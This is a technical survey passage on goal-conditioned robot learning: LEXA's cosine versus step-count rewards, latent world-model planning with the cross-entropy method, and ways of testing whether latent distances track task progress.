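The achiever is a goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a\mid s_t,e_g)$. The algorithm draws a goal image from the replay buffer, starts imagined rollouts from recorded situations, and trains the policy to maximise the goal reward along them. It doesn't relabel old steps, because the world model can generate new rollouts for any goal. The achiever also runs in the real environment for half of the episodes, and the data from these episodes corrects the model's errors along the routes the achiever takes.

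For the cosine reward, $q$ infers a model state $s_g$ from the goal image. The reward is the cosine similarity of $s_t$ and $s_g$, which is 1 minus their cosine distance.

The alternative is a network $d_\omega$ that takes two latents and predicts the number of steps between them. Its training pairs come from the achiever's imagined rollouts. For two states $k$ steps apart in a rollout of length $H$, the target is $k/H$. A tenth of the examples pair images from different trajectories and have the maximum target of 1. The reward is $-d_\omega(\hat e_t,e_g)$, where $\hat e_t$ is the latent that the model predicts for the current state.

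This step-count distance is learned, unlike the fixed formulas used so far. It reflects the current achiever's behavior, so an inefficient achiever makes goals seem further away than they are. LEXA's developers expect the estimates to approach the length of the shortest route as the achiever improves.

### Results in four environments

The benchmark has four simulated environments. In one, a two-legged walker must copy body poses such as lying down or balancing, and in another, a four-legged robot must do the same. RoboBins has a robot arm, two bins and two blocks. RoboKitchen has an arm that can operate a burner, a light switch, two cabinets, a microwave and a kettle.

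The table gives the percentage of test goals achieved at the end of an episode, averaged over the goals in each environment. It includes Skew-Fit and DDL. DDL is an earlier method that also learns step counts but has no separate explorer.

| Environment | What has to match the goal | LEXA, cosine | LEXA, step count | DDL | Skew-Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Body pose | 73.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 0.01 |
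| Quadruped | Body pose | 56.1 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
| RoboBins | Blocks, or the arm in reaching tasks | 45.8 | 69.4 | 35.4 | 15.8 |
| RoboKitchen | Objects | 6.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The cosine reward roughly doubled the success rate on body poses, but in the kitchen the success rate was about six times as high with the step count. Each method had only three training runs, but the gaps are large. In *Dr. Strategy*, Hamed, Kim and colleagues (2024) later ran the original code in RoboKitchen and got results similar to the published ones. Their own reimplementation, which also used step counts, reached 24.3%.

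Skew-Fit's low scores say little about its reward, because it ran in its original form, without a world model or an explorer.

### Scenes the robot controls directly

LEXA's developers explain the pattern by how much of the image the robot controls directly. In the pose tasks, only the robot's body has to change, so the more an image looks like the goal, the closer the robot usually is to reaching it. In a scene with objects, the arm is easier to move than the objects are. A reward for matching the whole image can then mostly reward matching the arm, and the resulting policies ignore the objects.

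Suppose that imagined rollouts last 15 steps, and that the goal image shows a block in the far bin with the arm raised. In the first situation, the arm is already raised but the block hasn't moved. The arm still has to descend, grasp the block, carry it, release it and rise again, which takes, say, 12 steps. In the second, the block is in the right bin and the arm only has to rise, which takes 3 steps. An accurate step count, divided by the rollout length and made negative, gives a reward of −0.8 in the first situation and −0.2 in the second. Cosine similarity may give the first a higher reward if the arm accounts for more of the model state than the block does. That is plausible, because the decoder is trained to reconstruct pixels and the arm covers more of them.

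### How well the explanation holds up

This explanation predicts the reversal between pose tasks and object tasks. But the environments differ in other ways too, so a comparison within one environment is more informative. Three of the eight RoboBins goals involve both blocks, and most of the difference between the two rewards came from those three. An agent that always achieved the other five goals, and only those, would score 62.5%. The step-count agent scored higher, so it must have achieved some two-block goals. The camera, arm and blocks were the same throughout, which rules out a difference in how visible the objects were.

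However, the cosine reward worked on the simpler RoboBins goals. If it made the agent ignore objects altogether, it should have failed on goals that required moving even one block. It seems more likely that the cosine reward gives objects too little weight, and that this matters most when a task is long and has several parts.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The LEXA paper attributes the larger gap there to the kitchen having many more objects, which are also less clearly visible than the blocks. A light switch covers few pixels, so the encoder might barely represent it. The encoder can't have missed the switch entirely, because the step-count agent used the same kind of encoder and solved several kitchen tasks. That supports the view that the cosine formula underweights information the encoder captures, but it doesn't show how much of the underweighting is due to the arm and how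 much to the objects being small.

The cosine reward compares model states, which include memory of earlier steps, while the step-count network compares latents of single images. The achiever collects half of the real data, so a better reward also improves the training data. Part of the cosine reward's advantage on body poses may be that it works from the start, while the step-count network has to learn its distance.

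A more direct test would remove the arm from the cosine comparison and change nothing else. *Know Thyself* did this for pixel distance and found a large effect, but LEXA's developers didn't try it.

### A comparison on fixed data

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later removed one of these complications by training agents on the same recorded data for both rewards. A learned network converted each text goal into a target model state. The paper trained one policy with cosine similarity to that target as its reward and another with predicted step counts. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an expert.

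Across five kitchen tasks, the cosine reward averaged 0.80 and the step count 0.78. Across seven walking and running tasks, which have no objects to move, the cosine reward averaged 0.30 and the step count 0.82. These results are almost the reverse of LEXA's.

The walking result shows that cosine distance can be a poor choice even when there are no objects. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained with cosine similarity often ended up running on the spot or creeping forward. Their true performance fell during training while their cosine reward rose. A robot can match a single target state taken from running without getting anywhere. LEXA's test goals were poses to hold, and its success measure for these tasks ignored the robot's position, so this problem couldn't show up.

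The kitchen result suggests that the right data can make up for a weak reward. The recorded data included practice by agents trained specifically on the light, the sliding cabinet, the microwave and the burner, and the cosine reward scored at least 0.97 on those four tasks. On the kettle, which had no such data, it scored 0.05, against 0.33 for the step count. LEXA, by contrast, had to discover every kitchen task for itself. But the data may not be the whole explanation, because a target inferred from text may also be less tied to one particular arm pose than a photograph is.

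### The older pushing and pickup tasks

LEXA used the step-count reward when it beat RIG and Skew-Fit on the pushing and pickup tasks from the Skew-Fit paper. Its developers concluded that pushing and picking up blocks from images was largely solved. The result can't show that step counts were the reason LEXA did better, because LEXA also had a world model and an explorer, and its developers reported no cosine version on these tasks. During exploration in RoboBins and RoboKitchen, LEXA came across the harder test tasks, which involved several objects, much more often than Skew-Fit did.

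### What later systems kept

Later researchers changed how LEXA explores more than how it rewards the achiever. *Planning Goals for Exploration* found that plain LEXA did worse than a version that collected data only with its explorer, so practising on random goals from the buffer didn't help. The paper's method, PEG, keeps LEXA's components and the step-count reward but chooses goals by simulation. For each candidate goal, it runs the achiever in the world model and estimates how much the explorer could discover from where the achiever ends up. PEG succeeded in about 30% of attempts to stack three blocks, while the other methods stayed close to zero. These tests used object positions and joint angles instead of images.

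Duan, Mao and Zhu (2024), in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation*, drop the explorer and its ensemble. Their agent travels between pairs of important past states, so the world model also learns how to undo actions, such as by unstacking blocks. Their method still trains an achiever in imagination with the step-count reward. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of reward with goals taken from demonstrations.

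Hamed and colleagues kept both policies and the step-count reward, and added a third policy that travels between landmarks, which are typical states from past experience. This raised success in a nine-room maze from about 20% to 94%, but didn't help in RoboKitchen. The landmark policy's reward uses squared distance between model states. In a larger maze, the policy sometimes got stuck at a green wall that looked like the landmark but was far from it, a mistake that step counts are meant to avoid.

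The explorer's disagreement reward has had more mixed results. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 exploration rewards and found that disagreement was among the strongest when robots learned from joint readings. In a Minecraft-like game that agents played from images, simple prediction error did particularly well.

On a real robot, the arm can interfere with the explorer as well as the achiever. Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA in two toy kitchens and found that its exploration went toward reducing uncertainty about the arm, which filled much of the image. Their own system, ALAN, masks out the robot and rewards changes in the rest of the scene, along with uncertainty about those changes. They then tried to reach goal images with each system's data, using the same procedure based on finding similar recorded trajectories.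 With LEXA's data, the robot opened a cabinet in 2 of 10 attempts and failed every time with a knife, a fridge and a shelf. With ALAN's data, it succeeded in all 10 attempts with the cabinet, 6 of 10 with the knife, 7 with the fridge and 8 with the shelf.

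## Planning towards a goal image in a latent world model

LEXA uses its world model to train a policy, which then chooses the actions. Several newer systems instead use the world model to plan at test time, without training a policy or a reward. Given a goal image, they search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal in latent space.

The world model in such a system learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards or task labels. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel are two examples. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced planning with a latent dynamics model (PLDM) and tested it in mazes. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls real robot arms.

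### The planning loop

The loop is nearly the same in all of these systems:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents $z_0$ and $z_g$.
2. The planner draws $N$ candidate action sequences, each $H$ steps long, from a Gaussian that starts with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The world model $f$ predicts a rollout for each candidate, with $\hat z_0=z_0$ and $\hat z_{t+1}=f(\hat z_t,a_t)$.
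4. The planner computes each candidate's planning cost, usually the squared distance between its last predicted latent and the goal latent.
5. It keeps the $K$ cheapest candidates, called elites, and refits the mean and variance of the Gaussian to them.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, it takes the mean of the Gaussian as its plan.
7. The robot executes some or all of the plan, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

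In symbols, the planner looks for

$$a^*_{0:H-1}=\arg\min_{a_{0:H-1}}\ \lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2 .$$

Steps 2 to 6 are the cross-entropy method, a general way to search by repeated sampling. Acting on a plan and then replanning from a new observation is called model predictive control.

In an invented example, a cart moves along a line and its latent is its position. It starts at 0, the goal is at 2, and a plan consists of one movement. The first round draws the movements −1.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.9, and the planner keeps two elites, 1.1 and 1.9. The next Gaussian therefore has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.4. It yields 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2, so the elites are 1.9 and 2.2, and the mean moves to 2.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15. After 12 samples, the mean is close to the correct movement of 2. But the Gaussian narrows quickly, so when good plans lie in several separate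 regions, the method can settle in the wrong one.

The cross-entropy method uses costs only to rank candidates, so squaring the distance does not change its result, although switching from Euclidean to L1 distance can. PLDM instead searches with MPPI, which averages all the candidates with weights proportional to $e^{-C/\lambda}$, where $C$ is the cost. With Sobal and colleagues' setting of $\lambda=0.005$, a candidate whose cost is 0.01 lower gets about seven times the weight, so the size of the cost differences matters as well as the ranking.

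### Typical settings

Maes and colleagues plan with LeWorldModel by sampling 300 candidate action sequences per round and keeping 30. They run 30 rounds on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disk pushes a T-shaped block to the position shown in an image, and 10 rounds on other tasks. Each prediction covers five actions, so a horizon of $H=5$ covers 25 actions. One plan on Push-T takes up to $300\times30\times5=45{,}000$ predictions, which the small model completes in under a second. DINO-WM needed 53 seconds for a search with 100 candidates and 10 rounds.

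Methods differ in how often the robot replans. LeWorldModel executes all 25 actions before it plans again, and since its tests allow 50 actions, it plans only twice. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) uses the same kind of model but executes only the first few blocks of five actions before replanning. When Zhou and colleagues let DINO-WM replan instead of executing a single plan to the end, success rose from 80% to 98% in a maze, from 74% to 96% in a task with a wall and a door, and from 86% to 90% on Push-T.

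The search method can matter even more. Because the world model is a neural network, a planner can also follow the gradient of the cost with respect to the actions. With LeWorldModel on Push-T, plain gradient descent succeeded in 26% of attempts, Adam (a more elaborate gradient method) in 84%, and the cross-entropy method in 96%. The encoder, predictor and distance were the same in all three cases, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the latent distance is bad. PLDM did about equally well with Adam (80%) and the cross-entropy method (78%).

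### How the systems compare

The table gives each system's results from its own paper. The tasks differ, so the success rates aren't a ranking.

| System | Encoder | Numbers in one latent | Planning cost | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Frozen DINOv2 image encoder | 75,264 (14 × 14 patches, 384 each) | Squared Euclidean distance, last state | 90% on Push-T |
| PLDM | Trained with the predictor | 512 (two rooms) or 12,168 (mazes) | Euclidean distance, summed over the rollout | 79.6% in two rooms |
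| V-JEPA 2-AC | Frozen V-JEPA 2 video encoder | 360,448 (16 × 16 patches, 1,408 each) | L1 distance, last state | 80% (cup) and 65% (box) for pick-and-place on real arms |
| LeWorldModel | Trained with the predictor | 192 | Squared Euclidean distance, last state | 96% on Push-T |

DINO-WM reached 90% success on Push-T, compared with 32% for the best earlier world model that Zhou and colleagues tested. When they replaced the grid of patches with DINOv2's single-vector summary of the whole image, success fell to 44%. LeWorldModel does well on the same task with one short vector, so a single vector can hold enough information if the encoder trains on the task's environment.

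DINO-WM's success also depended heavily on the amount of training data and the number of frames its predictor saw. It solved 8% of Push-T attempts when trained on 200 recorded trajectories, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with all 18,500. Giving the predictor the last three frames instead of one raised success from 76% to 92%, probably because several frames show how things are moving.

Adding a reconstruction loss made DINO-WM and LeWorldModel worse on Push-T, by 12 and 10 percentage points.

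Maes and colleagues also tested three of the systems on the same 50 Push-T trials, training each one three times. On average, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. The difference between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM equals two trials out of 50, which is too small to show that LeWorldModel is better. LeWorldModel's lead over PLDM is more convincing, especially since Maes and colleagues had tried 256 settings of PLDM's training loss on this task. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) later tested LeWorldModel on 2,000 trials per task. It succeeded in 91.5% of trials on Push-T, 85.0% when a two-joint arm had to match a pose, and 68.5% when a robot arm had to move a cube.

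These tests suit the planner because each goal is a state that a recorded trajectory reached 25 actions after the starting point, and LeWorldModel's rollouts are also 25 actions long. Success drops when goals lie well beyond the rollout.

PLDM's results show more clearly what planning offers over a trained policy. Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that train policies. In a two-room environment with plentiful, good data, PLDM scored lowest, at 79.6%, while the others scored between 86% and 100%. When no recorded trajectory passed through the door between the rooms, PLDM scored 34.4% and four of the others scored between 8% and 26%. The fifth, HILP, trains its latent space so that distances match the number of steps between states, and it solved every attempt with either dataset. In mazes with new layouts, however, only PLDM succeeded reliably.

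A planner can also switch tasks without retraining. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's cost and used a pursuer's position as the goal. The agent then moved away from the pursuer and escaped more effectively than HILP did.

V-JEPA 2-AC is the strongest evidence that this kind of planning works outside simulation. Its encoder learned from 22 million videos and images, and its predictor from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The researchers then tested it on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the recordings. The planner took 16 seconds to choose each action, evaluating 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds and looking only one action ahead. It always moved the hand to the position shown in the goal image, but it grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%.

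The pick-and-place success rates of 80% and 65% depended on more human help than a single goal image. The researchers also supplied an image of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination. The planner pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. A person had therefore worked out the intermediate steps, which a one-action planner can't find. Even so, the planner did better than Octo, an imitation-trained policy that succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box.

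The same planning method never completed pick-and-place when it used Cosmos, a video generation model. Planning each action took four minutes even with a tenth as many candidates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model quality from that of the amount of search.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the design of such planners in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* A joint-embedding predictive model predicts latents instead of pixels. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), their study identifies two key factors: making predictions depend on the robot's actions and making them in latent space. The latent may not need to be large, since *Causal-JEPA*, which represents a scene as a set of objects, plans about as well as patch-based models while using 1% as many latent features.

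### Which moment of the rollout to score

A rollout contains $H$ predicted states, and the planner has to turn their distances into one number. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel score only the last state. PLDM adds up the distances along the way:

$$C_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat z_t-z_g\rVert .$$

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, use the closest approach, here with cosine distance:

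$$C_{\text{min}}=\min_{1\le t\le H}\big[1-\cos(\hat z_t,z_g)\big].$$

The choice can change which plan wins. Here are three invented rollouts with their distances to the goal at each of four steps.

| Rollout | Distances | Last state | Closest approach | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 3, 4 | 4 | **1** | 12 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 2 | **2** | 2 | 16 |
| C | 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **11** |

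Scoring only the last state selects B, which makes a detour and ends nearest the goal. Scoring only the state closest to the goal selects A, which nearly reaches the goal and then moves away. This choice is fine if the robot can stop in time. Summing the distances over all steps selects C, which gets fairly close early and stays there. The sum discourages delay, but it also penalises every step of a necessary detour.

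Scoring only the last state can prevent progress when the robot executes just part of each plan. If it takes two steps of B and then replans, it is still at distance 5, because all of B's progress came in the steps it discarded. The same may happen with the next plan. Suppose the goal is two steps away and the horizon is five. Going there at once and then waiting has the same last-state cost as waiting for three steps and then going, so the cost does not favor setting off immediately.

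*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vesessook and Yang, examined this mismatch in planners of the LeWorldModel type. They found that scoring the state at step $H$ can make a usable model look bad when the robot replans before then. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part of the plan repaired performance on Push-T and in a two-room task. Summing the distances substantially repaired performance across a broader set of standard tasks.

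Choosing a better time step to score didn't help enough in a deceptive two-room task with a distant door, where the best planner that used a single latent score reached 26.5%. Giving the robot waypoints to pursue with a local controller raised that to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Vesessook and Yang recommend that benchmarks report the replanning interval and the scored time step along with the model's quality.

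Their finding doesn't explain every weak result. LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM in Maes and colleagues' own two-room test, where the agent executed each plan in full, so the scored state was the one it was meant to reach. The latent contained the necessary information, since a linear formula could recover the agent's position from it almost perfectly. Maes and colleagues suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure caused the weak result.

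### Errors that replanning leaves in place

RIG's policy can learn through practice to accept a temporary increase in distance, even though practice doesn't correct the distance that RIG uses as a reward. The planners described here don't learn from their attempts. If a planner fails because it ranks the wrong state as closer to the goal, it will rank the states the same way the next time it faces the same situation.

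Replanning helps with prediction errors because each new image replaces a predicted state with a real one. In one reaching test with V-JEPA 2-AC, the best-scoring action pointed in the right direction but was about half as long as the true movement. A robot can make up such a shortfall over the following steps, but it can't recover if its first actions do irreversible damage. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* therefore generates several possible futures for each plan, such as ice holding or breaking during a crossing.

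The search makes prediction errors worse because it favours candidates whose errors lower their cost. If 300 candidates would all end equally far from the goal, and the model's errors shift their costs at random with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest cost will typically be about 2.9 below the true value. The next round will sample around the candidate with that cost. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimising the final distance does not keep the actions, or the predicted latents, close to those in the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner limits each movement to about 13 cm, partly because larger ones were rare in its data.

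The encoder also limits planning. Push-T counts as solved only if the disk and the block are both near their positions in the goal image, but the planner ranks candidates by latent distance alone. Hara and Suzuki tested how precisely a linear formula could recover the position of a robot's hand from LeWorldModel's latent in a stacking task. The typical error was 3.2 cm, but success required the hand to be within 2 cm of its target. They then retrained the model with an extra loss for predicting the positions of the hand and the object, and left the planning cost unchanged. The stacking success rate rose by about 5 percentage points from 30.1%. On Push-T, where the extra loss covered the disk and the block, the success rate rose by 3.5 points.

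Perfect predictions wouldn't be enough either. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator and measured the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away.

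## How to test whether a latent distance tracks task progress

An attempt can fail because the distance ranked the wrong state as closer, the world model mispredicted an outcome, or the search never tried a good plan, so a failure alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The tests below examine the distance more directly. Most need true positions or step counts, so researchers usually run them in simulators or on recorded data.

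| Test | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Latent distance and true distance, over many states | True positions or step counts |
| Neighbour ordering | Two states one step apart from a third | A graph of which states connect |
| Expert percentile | An expert's actions and random ones | Demonstrations and a world model |
| Plan ranking | Predicted cost and real outcome of whole plans | A simulator that can run every plan |
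| Value-order correlation | Latent distance and the order of video frames | Successful demonstrations |
| EPIC distance | Two reward functions | The true reward and a chosen set of states |

### Ordering states

Spearman correlation measures whether two quantities put the same items in the same order. It replaces each value with its rank. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

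where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Suppose five states lie in a row, 1 to 5 steps from the goal.

| Steps to the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rank of the latent distance | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The rank differences are 0, 2, 2, −2 and −2, so $\rho_s = 1-96/120 = 0.2$. This is low even though only one of the four neighbouring pairs, the step from 4 to 3, is out of order. Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is 0.51, mainly because the nearest state is so far from the rest.

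An agent that always moves to the neighbour with the lowest latent distance would succeed from state 2. From state 5 it would move to state 4 and stop there. From state 3 it would also go to state 4, because 0.7 is less than 0.9. A planner that looks three steps ahead would not get stuck in state 4, because it would find state 1 from there. So whether a latent distance is good enough can depend on the planner.

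A latent distance can also have a high overall rank correlation with step count while putting most neighbouring states in the wrong order. For example, latent distances of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 for states 1 to 6 steps from the goal have a rank correlation of 0.83 with step count, but only two of the five neighbouring pairs are in order.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, define a version of neighbour ordering that is closer to the choice an agent faces. They take a state $h$ steps from the goal in a graph of recorded frames, and two of its neighbours, $u$ and $u'$, where $u$ is truly closer to the goal. The score is

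$$A(h)=\Pr\big[\lVert z_u-z_g\rVert^2<\lVert z_{u'}-z_g\rVert^2\big],$$

and guessing would give 0.5. In the five-state example, the right neighbour wins from state 2 but loses from states 3 and 4, so the score is 1 out of 3. Counting adjacent pairs had given 3 out of 4.

The graph can bias the result because it is built partly from the latent distance being tested. It links consecutive frames, and also frames from different recordings whose latents are close. For one maze, Sakib and colleagues repeated the measurement on a graph built from true positions and found the same loss of accuracy a few steps from the goal.

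A good ordering of states also doesn't guarantee that any action leads from one to the next. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the same paper compared two graphs by how well path length ordered the block's progress. Planning succeeded only 11% of the time with the higher-scoring graph (0.715) and 71% with the other (0.649). On two thirds of the higher-scoring graph's steps, the block jumped more than 15 pixels with no recorded push.

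### Which distance counts as true

The conclusion drawn from a rank correlation can reverse depending on which distance is chosen as the true one. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested three planning costs for LeWorldModel in an arena split into two rooms by a wall. The first was the usual squared latent distance. The second decoded the agent's position from the latent and measured straight-line distance. The third used a small network that learned how many steps separate two frames.

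The agent reached 49 of 50 goals that lay 100 steps away when it used the step-count cost and 44 when it used the decoded-position cost, even though the decoded-position cost correlated more closely with straight-line distance (0.99 versus 0.82). The gap is only five trials, but it plausibly arises because the step-count cost reflects the wall. For pairs of points equally far apart in a straight line, that cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them.

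With another set of world-model weights, which predicted less accurately, the order flipped, and the decoded-position cost beat the step-count cost by 70% to 34%. A step-count network trained only on latents of real images made errors that were 74% larger on predicted latents. Singh retrained the network on both kinds, which cut the difference to 11%, and measured the 34% after this retraining. A correlation measured on real images can therefore overstate how well a cost will work when the planner applies it to predicted latents.

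Rank correlation was still informative in this arena. Across four trained models, those with higher correlations (0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42) also succeeded more often on distant goals (80%, 66%, 26% and 14%, respectively). Prediction accuracy did not follow the same order, since the model with the largest known one-step error was the best planner. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only four models, each trained once, and they also differed in how they were trained.

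### Ordering actions

A planner compares the outcomes of different plans from one starting point, and those outcomes may be much more alike than states drawn from a whole dataset. Alrasheed and colleagues use expert demonstrations to test a latent distance on such outcomes. From a point in a demonstration, the world model predicts the outcome of the expert's next actions and of 100 random action sequences. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences whose predicted outcomes are closer to the target than the expert's. Random ranking would give an average of 50, and lower is better. They call the furthest target with an average percentile of 10 or less the "plannable range".

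The test doesn't require running the random sequences, so it can be used on recordings from real robots. But the expert's actions are easy to distinguish from random ones. When the rollout was long enough to reach the target, the expert's sequence ranked almost perfectly with all five encoders in the study, so the researchers had to make harder alternatives by slightly altering the expert's actions. The percentile also doesn't measure how the other 100 sequences rank against each other, although the cross-entropy method uses that order to pick its elites.

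In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) test whether latent cost ranks plans in the same order as real cost, a property they call "decision-metric alignment". For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they draw 64 random plans, compute each plan's latent cost with the world model, and run the plan in the simulator to get its real cost. They then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two costs for each pair and call the average over all pairs "Plan-Real Spearman". "CEM-stage Spearman" is the same measurement on the plans that the cross-entropy method is considering at the start, halfway through and at the end of its search.

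They applied these tests to LeWorldModel and to two variants with extra training losses. One variant also learns to infer the action that links two consecutive frames. The other, DA-LeWM, learns to infer both that action and the action a demonstration took on its way to a goal frame. All three plan with the same Euclidean cost. The table gives results on Push-T after one pass through the training data. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true state that a linear formula recovers from the latent.

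| Model | State $R^2$ | Random plans | Halfway | Final elites | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| With the action between frames | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

The latents contain about the same information in all three models, but the ranking of random plans and the success rate both improve with the extra losses. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the arrangement of the latents matters as well as their content, which seems right. But the two variants rank plans almost equally well at every stage and differ by 29 points in success, so the ranking scores don't explain most of DA-LeWM's gain. Each model also had only one training run. With ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% success, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues published for LeWorldModel.

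The scores are also noisy. The 0.40 for LeWorldModel comes from 15 start-goal pairs. Over 30 pairs, the same model scored 0.28 on random plans.

The near-zero correlations among the final elites look alarming, but a model can have them and still solve 93% of attempts. By the end of the search the surviving plans may all be similarly good, and then their order hardly matters. Wang and colleagues give a condition that shows why the order becomes hard to get right. Suppose the encoder stretches true distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted latent is never more than $\epsilon$ from the real one. Then

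$$\mu\, c_{\text{real}}-\epsilon\;\le\; c_{\text{latent}}\;\le\; L\, c_{\text{real}}+\epsilon ,$$

and plan $i$ is sure to rank ahead of plan $j$ if $\mu\, c_{\text{real}}^{(j)} > L\, c_{\text{real}}^{(i)}+2\epsilon$. With $\mu=1$, $L=1.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a plan that ends 1 unit from the goal is certain to beat only plans that end more than 1.7 units away. Random plans often differ by that much and elites rarely do.

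The real cost can be misleading too. On Push-T, Wang and colleagues used the plain Euclidean distance over seven numbers, including positions, velocities and the block's angle in radians. Success allows a position error of up to 20 units but an angle error of only up to 0.35 radians. A 90-degree angle error adds about as much to this cost as a position error of 1.6 units, so the test barely measures whether the latent distance gets rotation right.

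Random plans are also of little use when most of them have no effect on the task. In a task where a robot arm must move a cube, as many as 63 of 64 plans never touched the cube, so it stayed in exactly the same place. Wang and colleagues therefore report no rank correlation for that task.

### Distance along a demonstration

The easiest test to run uses only videos of success. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced value-order correlation, the rank correlation between a model's estimates of progress and the order of the frames in an expert's video. For a latent distance, the estimate is the negative distance from each frame to the last. A score of 1 means the distance falls at every step. According to the paper, the measure suits tasks whose frames have one natural order, which excludes wiping and stirring.

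Models that watch a whole video can get a high score by raising their progress estimate as time passes. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such models, therefore plays a recording forwards, then backwards, and checks that the estimate falls during the reversed part. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses reversed videos. A latent distance between two images passes this check automatically because each frame's distance is the same whichever way the video runs, so the check is not a useful test of latent distances.

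The more serious problem is that an expert's video contains no bad actions. A distance that falls whenever the arm approaches its final pose will fall along the demonstration, but it will fall just as steadily when the arm gets there without the object. Alrasheed and colleagues found that the distance decreased almost steadily along demonstrations, yet good and bad candidates received similar scores when the target lay beyond the rollout. *ViVa* (2026), which trains a progress estimator for tasks such as folding shirts, reports that a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better estimates, and instead checks whether the estimates drop when the robot makes a mistake. Recordings of failures would make a better test for latent distances too.

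### Comparing the reward functions themselves

When the latent distance serves as a reward, one can compare it with the true reward without training an agent. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Their method starts by putting each reward into a standard form. In the notation of *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), this is

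$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are random draws from a chosen set of states and actions. This removes terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which change the rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. The EPIC distance then depends on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards:

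$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A latent-distance reward $-d(z',z_g)$ depends only on the state the agent reaches, so converting it to EPIC's standard form just subtracts a constant, which does not affect a correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare image-and-text similarity with a true success signal. For the five states above, with the negative step count as the true reward, the Pearson correlation of 0.51 gives an EPIC distance of 0.50.

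The EPIC distance depends heavily on which states are included. Without the state next to the goal, the correlation across the other four is −0.6 and the EPIC distance rises to 0.89. *STARC* (2023), a later framework for comparing rewards, notes that the original definition of EPIC is somewhat unclear about whether the standard form and the correlation must use the same distribution.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. In their experiments, EPIC distance also predicted how well agents did after training on learned rewards, even in new environments. A large distance, however, does not show that an agent will do badly. Over states 0 to 4 steps from the goal, the negative step count has an EPIC distance of 0.38 from a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, although both make the shortest route optimal in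 a deterministic world.

### Why a probe or a success rate isn't enough

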